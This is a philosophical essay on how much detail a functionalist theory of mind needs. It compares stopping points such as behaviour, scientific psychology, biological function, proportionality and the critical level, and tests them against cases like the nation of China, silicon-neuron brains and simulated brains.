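If we describe the brain in Chalmers's abstract terms, as parts, states and rules, the machine fits the description even when the parts are single molecules. More detail of the same kind won't exclude the machine, because the engineers can add that detail to its records.

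The machine doesn't fit a description in physical terms. In a vacuum, two potassium ions a nanometre apart repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10^-10 newtons. The machine can store that number, but its processors don't push each other apart with that force. Physical terms alone exclude very little, though. A description that gives only a brain's weight (1.4 kilograms) and power use (17 watts) also fits some laptops.

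| | Abstract terms | Physical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Little detail | A crowd that follows a single card | A laptop of the right weight and power |
| Every molecule | A machine with a processor for each molecule | Only brains and near-duplicates |

The collapse argument depends on the bottom right-hand cell. The argument's fourth premise is false unless we add that functionalists must state the roles of mental states in physical terms, and adding detail gives them no reason to do that.

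In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Schwitzgebel points out that a functionalist can insist that pain tends to produce actual screaming, just as a poison has to make people actually ill. But engineers could meet this requirement on outputs by connecting a machine to a suitable body. Schwitzgebel says functionalists must still describe the relations among internal states abstractly. He adds that no two materials respond in exactly the same way to every disturbance, so anyone who wants to allow for minds in different materials has to ignore some differences.

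Someone who thinks, as Godfrey-Smith does, that the brain's electrical rhythms matter to experience has a reason to describe the brain's internal workings in physical terms as well. That reason justifies including the rhythms and whatever they depend on, but not the position of every water molecule.

### Does the machine have the brain's organization?

One could also defend the fourth premise by denying that the machine has the brain's organization even in the abstract sense. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, replaces names with variables, as Lewis does, and represents an organization as a set of claims about how parts change one another's states. Checking these claims against a real system requires what he calls a *carving*, a scheme for dividing the system into parts and deciding which state each part is in. On the most permissive view, a system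 has the organization if any carving makes the claims true.

Shiller shows how little this requires with an imaginary computer called the Number Mapper. It has three registers, each holding a single number. The first number represents everything a person is sensing, the second the total state of the person's brain, and the third the person's behaviour. An enormous table lists the next brain state and behaviour for every combination of brain state and sensory input. The computer has no separate part for each neuron, but we can say that a neuron is firing whenever the second register holds a number assigned to a brain state in which that neuron fires.

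The same method works for molecules. Blockhead seemed to fail any description that requires several states at once, because its only state is its place in a list. But if we may read many states off a single number, such a description no longer excludes machines like Blockhead, however detailed it is. Shiller acknowledges that nobody could build the Number Mapper, even with all the matter in the visible universe. The example still shows that functionalists need to limit how a system may be divided into states, as well as specify a level of detail.

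One of the limits Shiller considers is that different parts must consist of different material, which the Number Mapper violates. Another is that the parts themselves must do the causal work. Neurons act on one another directly, but in an ordinary computer, numbers stay in memory until a processor reads them and writes new ones. To make this second limit plausible, Shiller imagines a machine that dismantles a frozen brain and builds another in the state the first would have reached next. If the machine repeats this many times, the series of brains goes through the same states as a living one. Shiller's intuition is that the series would not be conscious.

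Intuitions about such a strange machine are weak evidence, and Shiller is unsure about most of the individual limits. He warns that some might exclude human brains. If these limits are right, many ordinary computers lack the brain's organization whatever program they run. But engineers could make the machine that has a processor for each molecule meet the limits, by giving each processor its own permanent memory and letting it act directly on its neighbours. Shiller says that his worries concern particular technical choices, not artificial consciousness in general. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) similarly classifies objections to digital consciousness by their level of detail and, separately, by how much they would rule out.

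Instead of limiting the carvings, a functionalist could add biological terms to the claims. Shiller says this would produce a hybrid of functionalism and the identity theory. These terms would also supply the physical vocabulary that the collapse argument needs, but adding them is an extra commitment that functionalists can decline, however much detail they include.

### Too fine for the identity theory

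If functionalists do use physical terms and include every molecule, their description of pain excludes machines, but it also excludes most brains in pain. During the millisecond or so that a nerve impulse lasts, a typical water molecule in the brain diffuses about two thousandths of a millimetre, thousands of times its own width. A description of where every molecule is therefore fits a brain only for an instant, so it can't cover two people with toothache, or even one person's toothache from one moment to the next.

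The collapse argument's fifth premise matches functionalism with an identity theory that describes brain states at the finest grain. At that grain, the two theories would count the same systems as having a given mental state. But nobody holds such an identity theory, because identity theorists need types of brain state that recur. Functionalism specified at the finest grain is therefore more detailed than the identity theory it was supposed to become.

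One participant in *Against functionalism*, an online dialogue with comments, suggests that if we keep accounting for physical differences, we may be left with nothing but the entire physical system. Another replies that consciousness is too robust to depend on an exact physical state, since it survives random noise, learning, alcohol, caffeine and fever. Many biological reactions roughly double in speed when the temperature rises by 10 °C, so a fever of three degrees might speed them up by about 23 per cent (a factor of 2^0.3).

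The fever example is good evidence that being conscious doesn't require exact reaction rates. It is weaker evidence that particular experiences don't require them, because the same participant accepts that the character of consciousness may change. A feverish brain is still made of living neurons, so the example doesn't help show that anything else could be conscious.

The collapse argument does better at a coarser level of detail. Identity theorists could define a physical type broad enough to cover everyone in pain, and functionalists could describe the role equally broadly but in terms of ions, membranes and voltages. The two theories might then count the same systems as being in pain, without treating each person's pain as a different type. But they would agree because the role was described in physical terms. If functionalists described it in equal detail but in abstract terms, they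 could still include a silicon system, unless Cao is right that only living tissue could fill the role.

### One property or two?

Even if the theories pick out the same systems, the argument needs its seventh premise to show that the role and the brain state are one property. Some philosophers, though, think the contrast between a role and what fills it is relative. Lycan wrote in 1981 that "'Neuron' can be as much a functional description as 'pain'", a remark Cao quotes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. We call a cell a neuron partly because it receives signals and passes them on.

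Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, explains Lycan's view with one of Lycan's own examples. A device that recognizes faces might contain a scanner, which contains a light meter, which contains light-sensitive chemicals. The scanner is part of the device's structure, but it also has a function, and the light meter is part of the scanner's structure. If Lycan is right, someone who identifies pain with the firing of certain neurons has already described it partly in functional terms. The identity theory would then be a kind of functionalism at a lower level, rather than functionalism becoming the identity theory. Lycan still thought it implausible that mental states are best identified with anything as specific as neuroanatomy.

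Johnson objects that psychological and neural descriptions don't belong to a single series of wholes and parts. A cell is made of molecules, but a carrier of hereditary information isn't made of genes in that sense. "Carrier of hereditary information", "gene" and "segment of DNA" all describe the same material. This is a fair point about the material, but it doesn't make the properties identical. Some viruses carry their hereditary information in RNA, so something can have the functional property of carrying hereditary information without being DNA.

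In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block discusses Daniel Dennett's more sweeping claim that all science is functionalist because matter is important only for what it can do. On this view, even physics describes roles. Electric charge, for example, is whatever makes particles attract and repel one another in certain ways. Even if this is right, the molecule-tracking machine would not fit a physical description of the brain, because the role of charge includes attracting any opposite charge nearby, and the numbers in the machine's memory don't attract anything.

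Block replies that a role property and the property that fills the role are distinct at every level. A pill is a sleeping pill if it has some property that causes sleep. Phenobarbital and diazepam cause sleep through different chemical structures. If the laws of nature allowed only these two structures to cause sleep, "has one of these two structures" and "has some structure that causes sleep" would apply to exactly the same pills. But if a third structure had also caused sleep, only the second phrase would have applied to pills with that structure.

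Block adds that two facts can hold in exactly the same possible worlds and still differ in *ground*, meaning that one holds because the other does. The set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, and not the other way round, though neither could exist without the other. So a functionalist and an identity theorist could agree on every detail of neuroscience and still disagree about what makes two pains alike.

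The best support for the seventh premise is Kim's view that real properties must have causal powers of their own. If having some state or other that fills the pain role adds nothing to the causal powers of that state, then on Kim's view having the role property is not a further fact. Block disagrees because he thinks role properties do have effects. Without Kim's view or something like it, the premise is unsupported, and the role property and the physical property remain different in nature even where exactly the same things have both.

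Block also argues that roles can't be all there is to physics. In the physics of the 1960s, neutrons and antineutrons had the same role. Each is annihilated when it meets the other kind, but not when it meets its own. Someone discussing physics by radio with distant aliens could not have found out whether the aliens were made of matter or antimatter. Lewis thought a definition could distinguish such particles by mentioning which kind is found "hereabouts". Block answers that being nearby can't be part of what makes something a neutron.

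The example is out of date, as Block indicates. Experiments since 1964 have shown that matter and antimatter behave slightly differently, and the aliens could use the difference to work out which they were made of. Block says that present-day physics allows a more complicated version. But even a successful version would show only that roles leave out something about particles. An antimatter person in an antimatter world would have nearly the same physical organization as one of us, and it is hard to believe that such a person would feel no pain, so what the roles leave out may make no difference to minds.

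### Quantum detail

Below the level of molecules, a description has to deal with *superpositions*, in which a particle is in a combination of two states at once. According to the no-cloning theorem of 1982, no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Suppose a device could turn one particle in state A into two particles in state A, and do the same for state B. By the rules of quantum theory, its effect on a superposition is the sum of its effects on A and B. Leaving out constants,

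A + B → AA + BB

But two separate copies of the superposition would be

(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB

The device therefore fails to copy the superposition, although it copies A and B perfectly.

So nobody could copy a brain's exact quantum state into a second brain while leaving the first unchanged. The theorem doesn't prevent two brains from being in the same quantum state by chance, so the laws of nature still allow exact duplicates. But a theory that required particular positions of molecules for pain would already be more specific than the identity theory, and one that required a particular quantum state would be more specific still.

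In his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson asks whether brains have a clean digital layer, as computers do. A computer's bits determine what it does next, and the quantum states of its atoms matter at most as random noise. If brains have a similar layer, someone could copy everything relevant to thought without copying a quantum state. If they don't, unmeasurable quantum events might affect whether an ion channel opens and so whether a neuron fires. Aaronson regards this as an open empirical question. In a noisy brain, such a layer would have to fix the probabilities of what happens next, and he takes seriously the possibility that some of these quantum events have no definite probabilities.

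Physicists have made more progress on how long superpositions could last in the brain. Collisions with surrounding particles destroy the observable effects of a superposition, a process called *decoherence*. Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that decoherence happens far too quickly for superpositions to play a part in thought. He was arguing partly against Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that consciousness depends on quantum computation in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski published a reply in 2002.

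| | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark: neuron both firing and not firing | about 10^-20 |
| Tegmark: superposition in a microtubule | about 10^-13 |
| Reply: microtubule, after corrections | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Reply: microtubule, with shielding | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Tegmark's range for processes involved in thought | 10^-3 to 10^-1 |

Hagan and his colleagues objected that Tegmark had modelled a different superposition from the one in the theory. They also pointed out that by his formula superpositions would last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists expect. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the corrected times are still too short. To reach a hundredth of a second, Hagan and his colleagues had to suppose that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules protect the superposition, and they had not measured this in a living brain.

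Short-lived quantum effects can still matter. Deuterium, for example, slows reactions because of a quantum effect, the vibration that remains in a bond at its lowest energy. But a functional description can include the resulting reaction rate as a single number, without mentioning quantum states. If quantum events contribute only random noise, the description can include their probabilities and leave out the rest.

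If lasting superpositions of many particles turned out to matter, the machine with a processor for each molecule might not fit even an abstract description of the brain. Describing a superposition of n particles with two states each can take 2^n numbers, so 300 particles can require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer avoids this problem because it puts its own particles into a superposition instead of listing the numbers. It could therefore use a comparable number of particles to have the same abstract organization as the brain, and a functionalist who wanted to exclude it would again have to use physical terms.

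## The proposed stopping points compared across the cases

The cases so far have suggested seven levels of detail at which functionalists might stop, but each level was presented with examples that suited it. The table below applies all seven to the same six systems.

"Yes" means the system matches an ordinary person at that level of detail. The nation of China here has one citizen for each neuron, and the silicon-neuron brain has one chip for each. The simulated brain is a program on an ordinary computer that calculates what each neuron would do. All three control a humanlike body. For the notebook, "yes" means Otto and his notebook together match Inga and her memory. For the octopus, "yes" means the state an injury produces matches human pain.

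| Stopping point | Nation of China | Notebook | Octopus | Silicon-neuron brain | Simulated brain | Molecular duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | yes | roughly | roughly | yes | yes | yes |
| Categories of scientific psychology | yes | disputed | disputed | yes | yes | yes |
| Detail that fixes behaviour | yes | no | no | yes | disputed | yes |
| Robustness under natural variation | open | open | open | open | open | yes |
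| Closure under the dynamics | yes | no | no | yes | disputed | yes |
| Biological function | no, if Cao is right | no | disputed | no, if Cao is right | no, if Cao is right | yes |
| Full physical detail | no | no | no | no | no | yes, for an instant |

A "no" doesn't always mean the system lacks a mind. On Chalmers's principle, an octopus could fail to match a human brain and still feel pain. But functionalists who say that pain *is* filling a role described neuron by neuron would have to deny that octopuses feel it.

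### The disputed entries

It is unclear whether psychologists would count Otto's notebook as memory. Rupert defines human memory partly by effects that the notebook lacks, while Wheeler thinks psychologists already use a more general notion that could include it. The notebook clearly fails the next test, proposed by Chalmers, because Otto and his notebook don't have Inga's neural organization. Chalmers also argued that the notebook contains Otto's beliefs. These views are compatible because the test is about experience and the notebook argument is about belief. A functionalist may therefore need different levels of detail for different mental states.

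Whether the octopus shares our psychological categories depends on whether some psychological laws hold across species, as Putnam hoped. Its entry for biological function is also uncertain, because nobody has specified how closely its neurons would have to match ours. They are living cells that signal with chemicals, so they do many of the things that Cao considers important.

The simulated brain has two disputed entries because Shiller doubts whether ordinary computers can have a brain's organization. If those doubts are justified, the silicon-neuron brain passes and the simulated one fails, though both follow the same rules. The "yes" entries for closure assume that the chips and citizens reproduce everything in the closed description, which may include neuropeptides as well as spikes.

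The row for natural variation is mostly open because the rule doesn't settle whether features that all normal people share, such as living neurons, are necessary. People do differ in how much they write down, so under the rule, it doesn't matter whether someone uses a notebook if the function is finding the museum. But if the function is remembering as psychologists describe it, the notebook may not perform that function.

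Every row counts the molecular duplicate as a match, but this too is disputable. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, considers a being that is internally just like you but came together by chance in a swamp. On most materialist accounts, a thought is about water partly because of the thinker's past dealings with water, and the swamp being has had none. Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, accept that experience depends on such relations too. If they are right, the duplicate might lack your experiences because it has no history, even though it matches you in every physical detail. Specifying its brain in finer detail would not change this.

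No stopping point in the table excludes the nation but includes the silicon-neuron brain. A functionalist who is sure that the nation feels nothing and that the silicon-neuron brain feels something therefore needs a further requirement, such as speed.

### Letting psychologists choose the categories

Psychofunctionalists have a fairly natural reason to stop where they do. Psychologists explain what people do in terms of attention, memory stores and comparisons between items, and they can often do so without mentioning ion channels. If mental states are the states that appear in these explanations, further detail belongs to another science. This stopping point excludes Blockhead, which has no such states, but doesn't require a mind to have neurons.

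A complete psychology would mention many processes, some of which have little to do with experience. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, propose a way to select the relevant ones. They assume that functionalism is true and ask how awareness of a piece of information changes the ways people can use it.

Experimenters usually make a stimulus invisible by weakening it, so people may respond differently to visible and invisible stimuli simply because they have less information about the invisible ones. Suppose instead that a faint dot appears on the left or right of a screen, and people guess the side correctly 75 per cent of the time, both when they report seeing the dot and when they don't. If the dot guides their attention better when they report seeing it, the difference is harder to attribute to poorer information.

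Thorat and Chopra conclude from experiments with controls of this general kind that awareness is most clearly linked to the control of attention. The evidence linking awareness to people's evaluation of their own performance is narrower. People can sometimes connect a simple feature with its location, and retrieve the connection later, without being aware of it. A functionalist could therefore include the control of attention in a description of conscious experience and leave out this kind of memory.

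This method improves on choosing by intuition because it gives evidence for leaving something out. But Thorat and Chopra point out that two things can change together without sharing a mechanism, so the links don't establish what consciousness consists in. The method also doesn't determine how closely another creature's attention must resemble ours, which philosophers call the specificity problem. Because the experiments rely on people's reports, they can't establish whether a crowd that controlled attention in the same way would experience anything.

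### No more detail than the effect requires

Stephen Yablo's principle of *proportionality* gives a more general reason for leaving detail out. He argued in 1992 that a cause should be described with neither too much nor too little detail for its effect. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) gives his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and no others. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any shade of red.

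Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, turns this into a test. One possible cause *screens off* another from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A cause must screen off every more specific version of itself, and no less specific version may screen it off. For Sophie there are three candidates:

- *Scarlet* fails. If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet.
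- *Coloured* fails. If the target had been coloured but not red, it might have been blue, and she would not have pecked. So being coloured doesn't screen off being red.
- *Red* passes, because it screens off scarlet and being coloured doesn't screen it off.

To the worry that a pain plays no part in causing a wince if a brain state is enough to cause it, Yablo replies that the pain may be the better candidate for the cause. The same test can be applied to descriptions of someone who has just burned a hand.

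| Possible cause of the wince | What if it had been otherwise? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state of every molecule in the brain | The same cells fire with a few water molecules elsewhere, and the person still winces | Too much detail |
| This exact pattern of firing | The pain comes with a slightly different pattern, and the person still winces | Too much detail |
| Pain | A warm tingle replaces the pain, and the person doesn't wince | About right |
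| Some sensation or other | The sensation might have been the tingle | Too little detail |

This is a good argument against describing pain molecule by molecule, but a weaker one for minds without neurons, because the test depends on what would have happened in the situation most like the actual one. If this person's pain had come about differently, the cause would almost certainly have been slightly different neural firing, not silicon. The test shows that small neural differences don't matter to the wince, which the crab's stomach circuit had already made plausible.

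The main objection to proportionality is that the right level of detail for the cause depends on the effect. If the effect is a change in blood flow on a brain scan, a description of which cells fired may be proportional and "pain" may be too vague. If it is the exact tension in each muscle of the face, even the pattern of firing may need more detail. A functionalist could reply that only the effects in pain's role count, such as wincing and wanting relief. But those effects can also be described in more or less detail, and proportionality settles how to describe the cause only after we have chosen how to describe them.

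The principle also cannot be used to choose between descriptions when neither is a more detailed version of the other, such as one that includes timing and one that includes power. Yablo considers a stronger principle, on which a cause must beat every rival, and shows why it is too strict. Suppose that any candidate has an even chance of screening off any other. To beat one rival, a candidate must screen it off and not be screened off by it, and the chance of both is 1/4. If there are five candidates, each has a (1/4)⁴ chance of beating the other four. At most one can do so, so the chance that any of them does is 5 × (1/4)⁴, or about 2 per cent. The figures are crude, but they suggest that when many unrelated descriptions are compared, usually none would beat all the others.

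Other critics doubt the principle itself. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that mental states can cause effects to which they are not proportional. For instance, a throbbing pain might make someone wince even though any equally bad pain would have done so, and it would be odd to deny that the throbbing pain was the cause. Tiehen prefers theories on which a mental state and its realizer can both cause the same effect.

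*Crimson brain, red mind* raises a different objection, that pain is not related to brain states as red is to crimson. Two shades of red can't cover the same spot, but nothing obviously prevents a creature from having two realizers of pain at once. This threatens the comparison with colours more than it threatens the screening-off test. Yablo's later version of the test also covers conjunctions, such as being red and round, which don't behave like shades of a colour either.

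### The critical level

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) look for a single level by asking about consciousness directly. They arrange descriptions of a system in five levels and connect the levels with *coarse-graining maps*, which group states as p did in the definition of closure.

| Level, from most to least detailed | What it describes | What the map to the next level discards |
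|---|---|---|
| Organism and environment | How a creature and its surroundings affect each other | The particular surroundings |
| Organism | How the creature regulates and maintains itself | What its parts do for the organism |
| Causal structure | How the physical parts constrain one another | How the hardware carries out each step |
| Computation | The abstract steps from one state to the next | The internal states |
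| Behaviour | Responses to inputs | |

Sorting a list of names shows how the last two levels differ. A laptop and a person with index cards match at the level of computation if they follow the same procedure. A computer that uses a different procedure but produces the same list matches them only in behaviour.

The *critical level* is the coarsest level of description that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. Two systems that match at a coarser level could still differ in what they experience, while a finer level includes differences that don't affect experience. Computational functionalists think the critical level is computation, and biological naturalists think it is a finer level.

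The definition resembles the one for closure. Let p(x) be the description of a system in state x at some level, and let c(x) be what the system experiences. The level has enough detail if

p(x) = p(y) implies c(x) = c(y).

The critical level is the coarsest of the five that meets this condition. The right-hand side of the closure condition was about the system's next state, which scientists can try to observe. Here it is about experience, so anyone applying the definition must already know which systems differ in experience, which is the question in dispute for the crowd and the silicon brain.

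The definition also depends on a list of levels. If any grouping of states were allowed, the coarsest one that met the condition would put together all the states with the same experience, which would be correct but useless. Chandaria and colleagues choose their five levels because existing theories of consciousness disagree about them, and they would add another if a theory required it. So the definition is a clear way to state what each theory claims, but it doesn't help to choose between them. In their illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how much credence each level gets and how one interprets the evidence.

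Their hierarchy also combines two separate choices: how much of the world to include and how finely to describe it. Some of the maps reduce detail, while others narrow the boundary of the system, as Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge. They place the view that minds extend into the world at the most detailed level, because only that level includes the environment. But Clark's argument for the notebook relied on describing memory coarsely, so a view can include the environment without describing it in fine detail.

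### Materials as restrictions on a level

Chandaria and colleagues treat theories that require a particular material or mechanism as restrictions on what may fill the roles at an existing level, not as separate levels. Johnjoe McFadden's theory, for instance, requires the parts of a conscious system to form a causally integrated whole, which is a requirement about causal structure. It adds the restriction that electromagnetic fields must do the integrating. The view that only carbon chemistry can support consciousness likewise restricts what may fill the roles at the level of the organism.

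A restriction can be *indirect* or *direct*, which roughly matches Seth's distinction between weak and strong dependence on a material. Cao's argument about living neurons supports an indirect restriction, because what matters is still whether something fills the role. Block's suggestion about electrochemical signalling is a direct restriction, because the mechanism itself matters.

Chandaria and colleagues say that neither kind amounts to an identity theory, because many physically different systems could share the required mechanism. They are right that such a restriction can allow systems other than brains. But they contrast it with a theory that requires one specific physical implementation, which is narrower than the types identity theorists need. A direct restriction to electrochemical systems is close to an identity theory that equates pain with a broad physical type whose members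 include things other than brains.

The distinction between a restriction and an extra level of detail also depends partly on how the description is written. Chandaria and colleagues note that "this role, filled by this mechanism" could be replaced with a finer level that describes both. Restrictions at several levels would then produce descriptions that can't all be ordered from coarse to fine. A functionalist could add only the one physical detail there is a reason to include, such as the brain's electrical rhythms. Chandaria and colleagues also observe that even theories that require a special material don't require every microphysical detail.

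### Is any level the right one?

Chandaria and colleagues assume that researchers can discover how experience depends on a system's organization. Papineau thinks research will narrow the possibilities but never to just one, even if consciousness is entirely physical.

Suppose that scientists find a physical property, P, that people have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. People with P will also have a structural property, S, the causal organization that P produces. To separate the two, we need a being with S but not P, such as a silicon double of a person. If we prick it with a pin and ask whether it hurts, it will say yes. But S would make it say yes whether pain is S or P, so its answer is not evidence for either view.

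Papineau allows that the problem could arise even between ordinary people. If men's and women's brains carried out the same computations for pain with different arrangements of neurons, women could trust other women's reports of pain, but they could not rule out that men meant something else by the word. He thinks that we can trust one another's reports because normal people are in fact alike in the relevant physical ways. But no two brains are exactly alike, so this assumes that some differences between them are irrelevant. Papineau needs something like the rule about natural variation to separate his cautious view of the silicon double from a general doubt about other people.

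He concludes that our concept of pain is too vague to determine whether it refers to P or to S, not that the truth about the double is hidden. He borrows a comparison from Block, in which an Arctic community has a word for whale oil and traders bring a petroleum product that looks the same and burns just as well. If the community has never had to distinguish a substance from its use, there may be no fact about whether the old word covers the new product. Similarly, we formed the concept of pain from human pains, and P and S pick out the same ones.

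Most people will feel that the cases differ, because the double either hurts or doesn't. Papineau says that the double definitely feels however it feels, and that only the application of our word is unclear. He says the same about the word "conscious", and thinks there seems to be a further question because we imagine pain as something over and above the physical facts. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that the version of his argument in a 2002 book fails to establish that the concepts are vague. The weakest step is arguably the inference that nothing separates P from S because human cases don't. If one of the two is a much more natural category than the other, the word might refer to it for that reason alone.

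In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012), Geoffrey Lee considers whether any category stands out in this way. He argues that if consciousness is a complex physical or functional property, it probably has many near neighbours that are just as significant. Some have slightly different boundaries, some belong to a more abstract or more detailed level of functional description, and some are what a hypothetical alien has instead of consciousness.

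Suppose that human consciousness involves neurons firing together 40 times a second, which combines information from different parts of the brain. An alien without neurons might combine information by a quite different process. Lee allows that the alien might then not be conscious. But its inner state could play a similar role and be as important a feature of the world as consciousness, in which case Lee calls the alien *quasi-conscious*.

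Lee's view differs from Papineau's because his question about the alien can have a definite answer, though that answer wouldn't reveal an important boundary. Derek Parfit said something similar about whether a person survives teleportation, but he found it incredible that the difference between great pain and no feeling at all could be so empty. Lee thinks materialists who agree with Parfit about pain expect too much of a complex material property. In this paper he argues mainly about how deep a division in nature consciousness marks, and mostly leaves aside whether hurting a quasi-conscious alien would be as bad as hurting a person.

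Lee names Block as one of the materialists who may have to accept this. Block has replied that Lee gives the third-person view too much authority. Synchronized firing may look no more remarkable from outside than whatever an alien has in its place, but people learn that pain matters by being in pain, not by comparing mechanisms. The complaint is fair if Lee's argument counts only what an outside observer could discover. However, a person in pain has both P and S and can't feel which of them makes it hurt. The first-person view may therefore show that consciousness is important without showing at which level we should describe it.

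### What each rule holds fixed

Every rule except full physical detail holds something fixed and ignores whatever makes no difference to it.

| Rule | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | Responses to every input |
| Scientific psychology | The generalizations that psychologists rely on |
| Detail that fixes behaviour | Behaviour, and the organization that produces it |
| Natural variation | A function, such as the stomach's rhythm |
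| Closure | The future of whatever the description starts with |
| Biological function | What living cells do for one another |
| Proportionality | A chosen effect |
| Critical level | Experience |

The rules hold different things fixed, so they can disagree about a single machine. One example is a silicon brain whose chips reproduce a person's spikes almost perfectly for a minute but leave out neuropeptides. Over a day, its moods and habits drift away from the person's. When someone pricks its finger, it winces and complains.

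The machine's behaviour matches the person's if the test is a short conversation, but not if the test lasts a week. A psychologist who studies attention may find nothing missing, while one who studies learning will probably find that something is. The description of the machine's spikes is nearly closed over a minute but not over a day. Under the rule about natural variation, the drift doesn't matter if healthy people drift as much, but we can't use the rule to decide whether the chips matter. Cao would say the machine doesn't do what brain cells do. By proportionality, we can ignore the missing neuropeptides when we explain the wince, but not when we explain the mood that evening. To apply the critical level, we would have to know whether neuropeptides affect what pain feels like or only what people do about it. Papineau would say that once we know everything about how the machine works,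 the only question left may be whether to call its state "pain".
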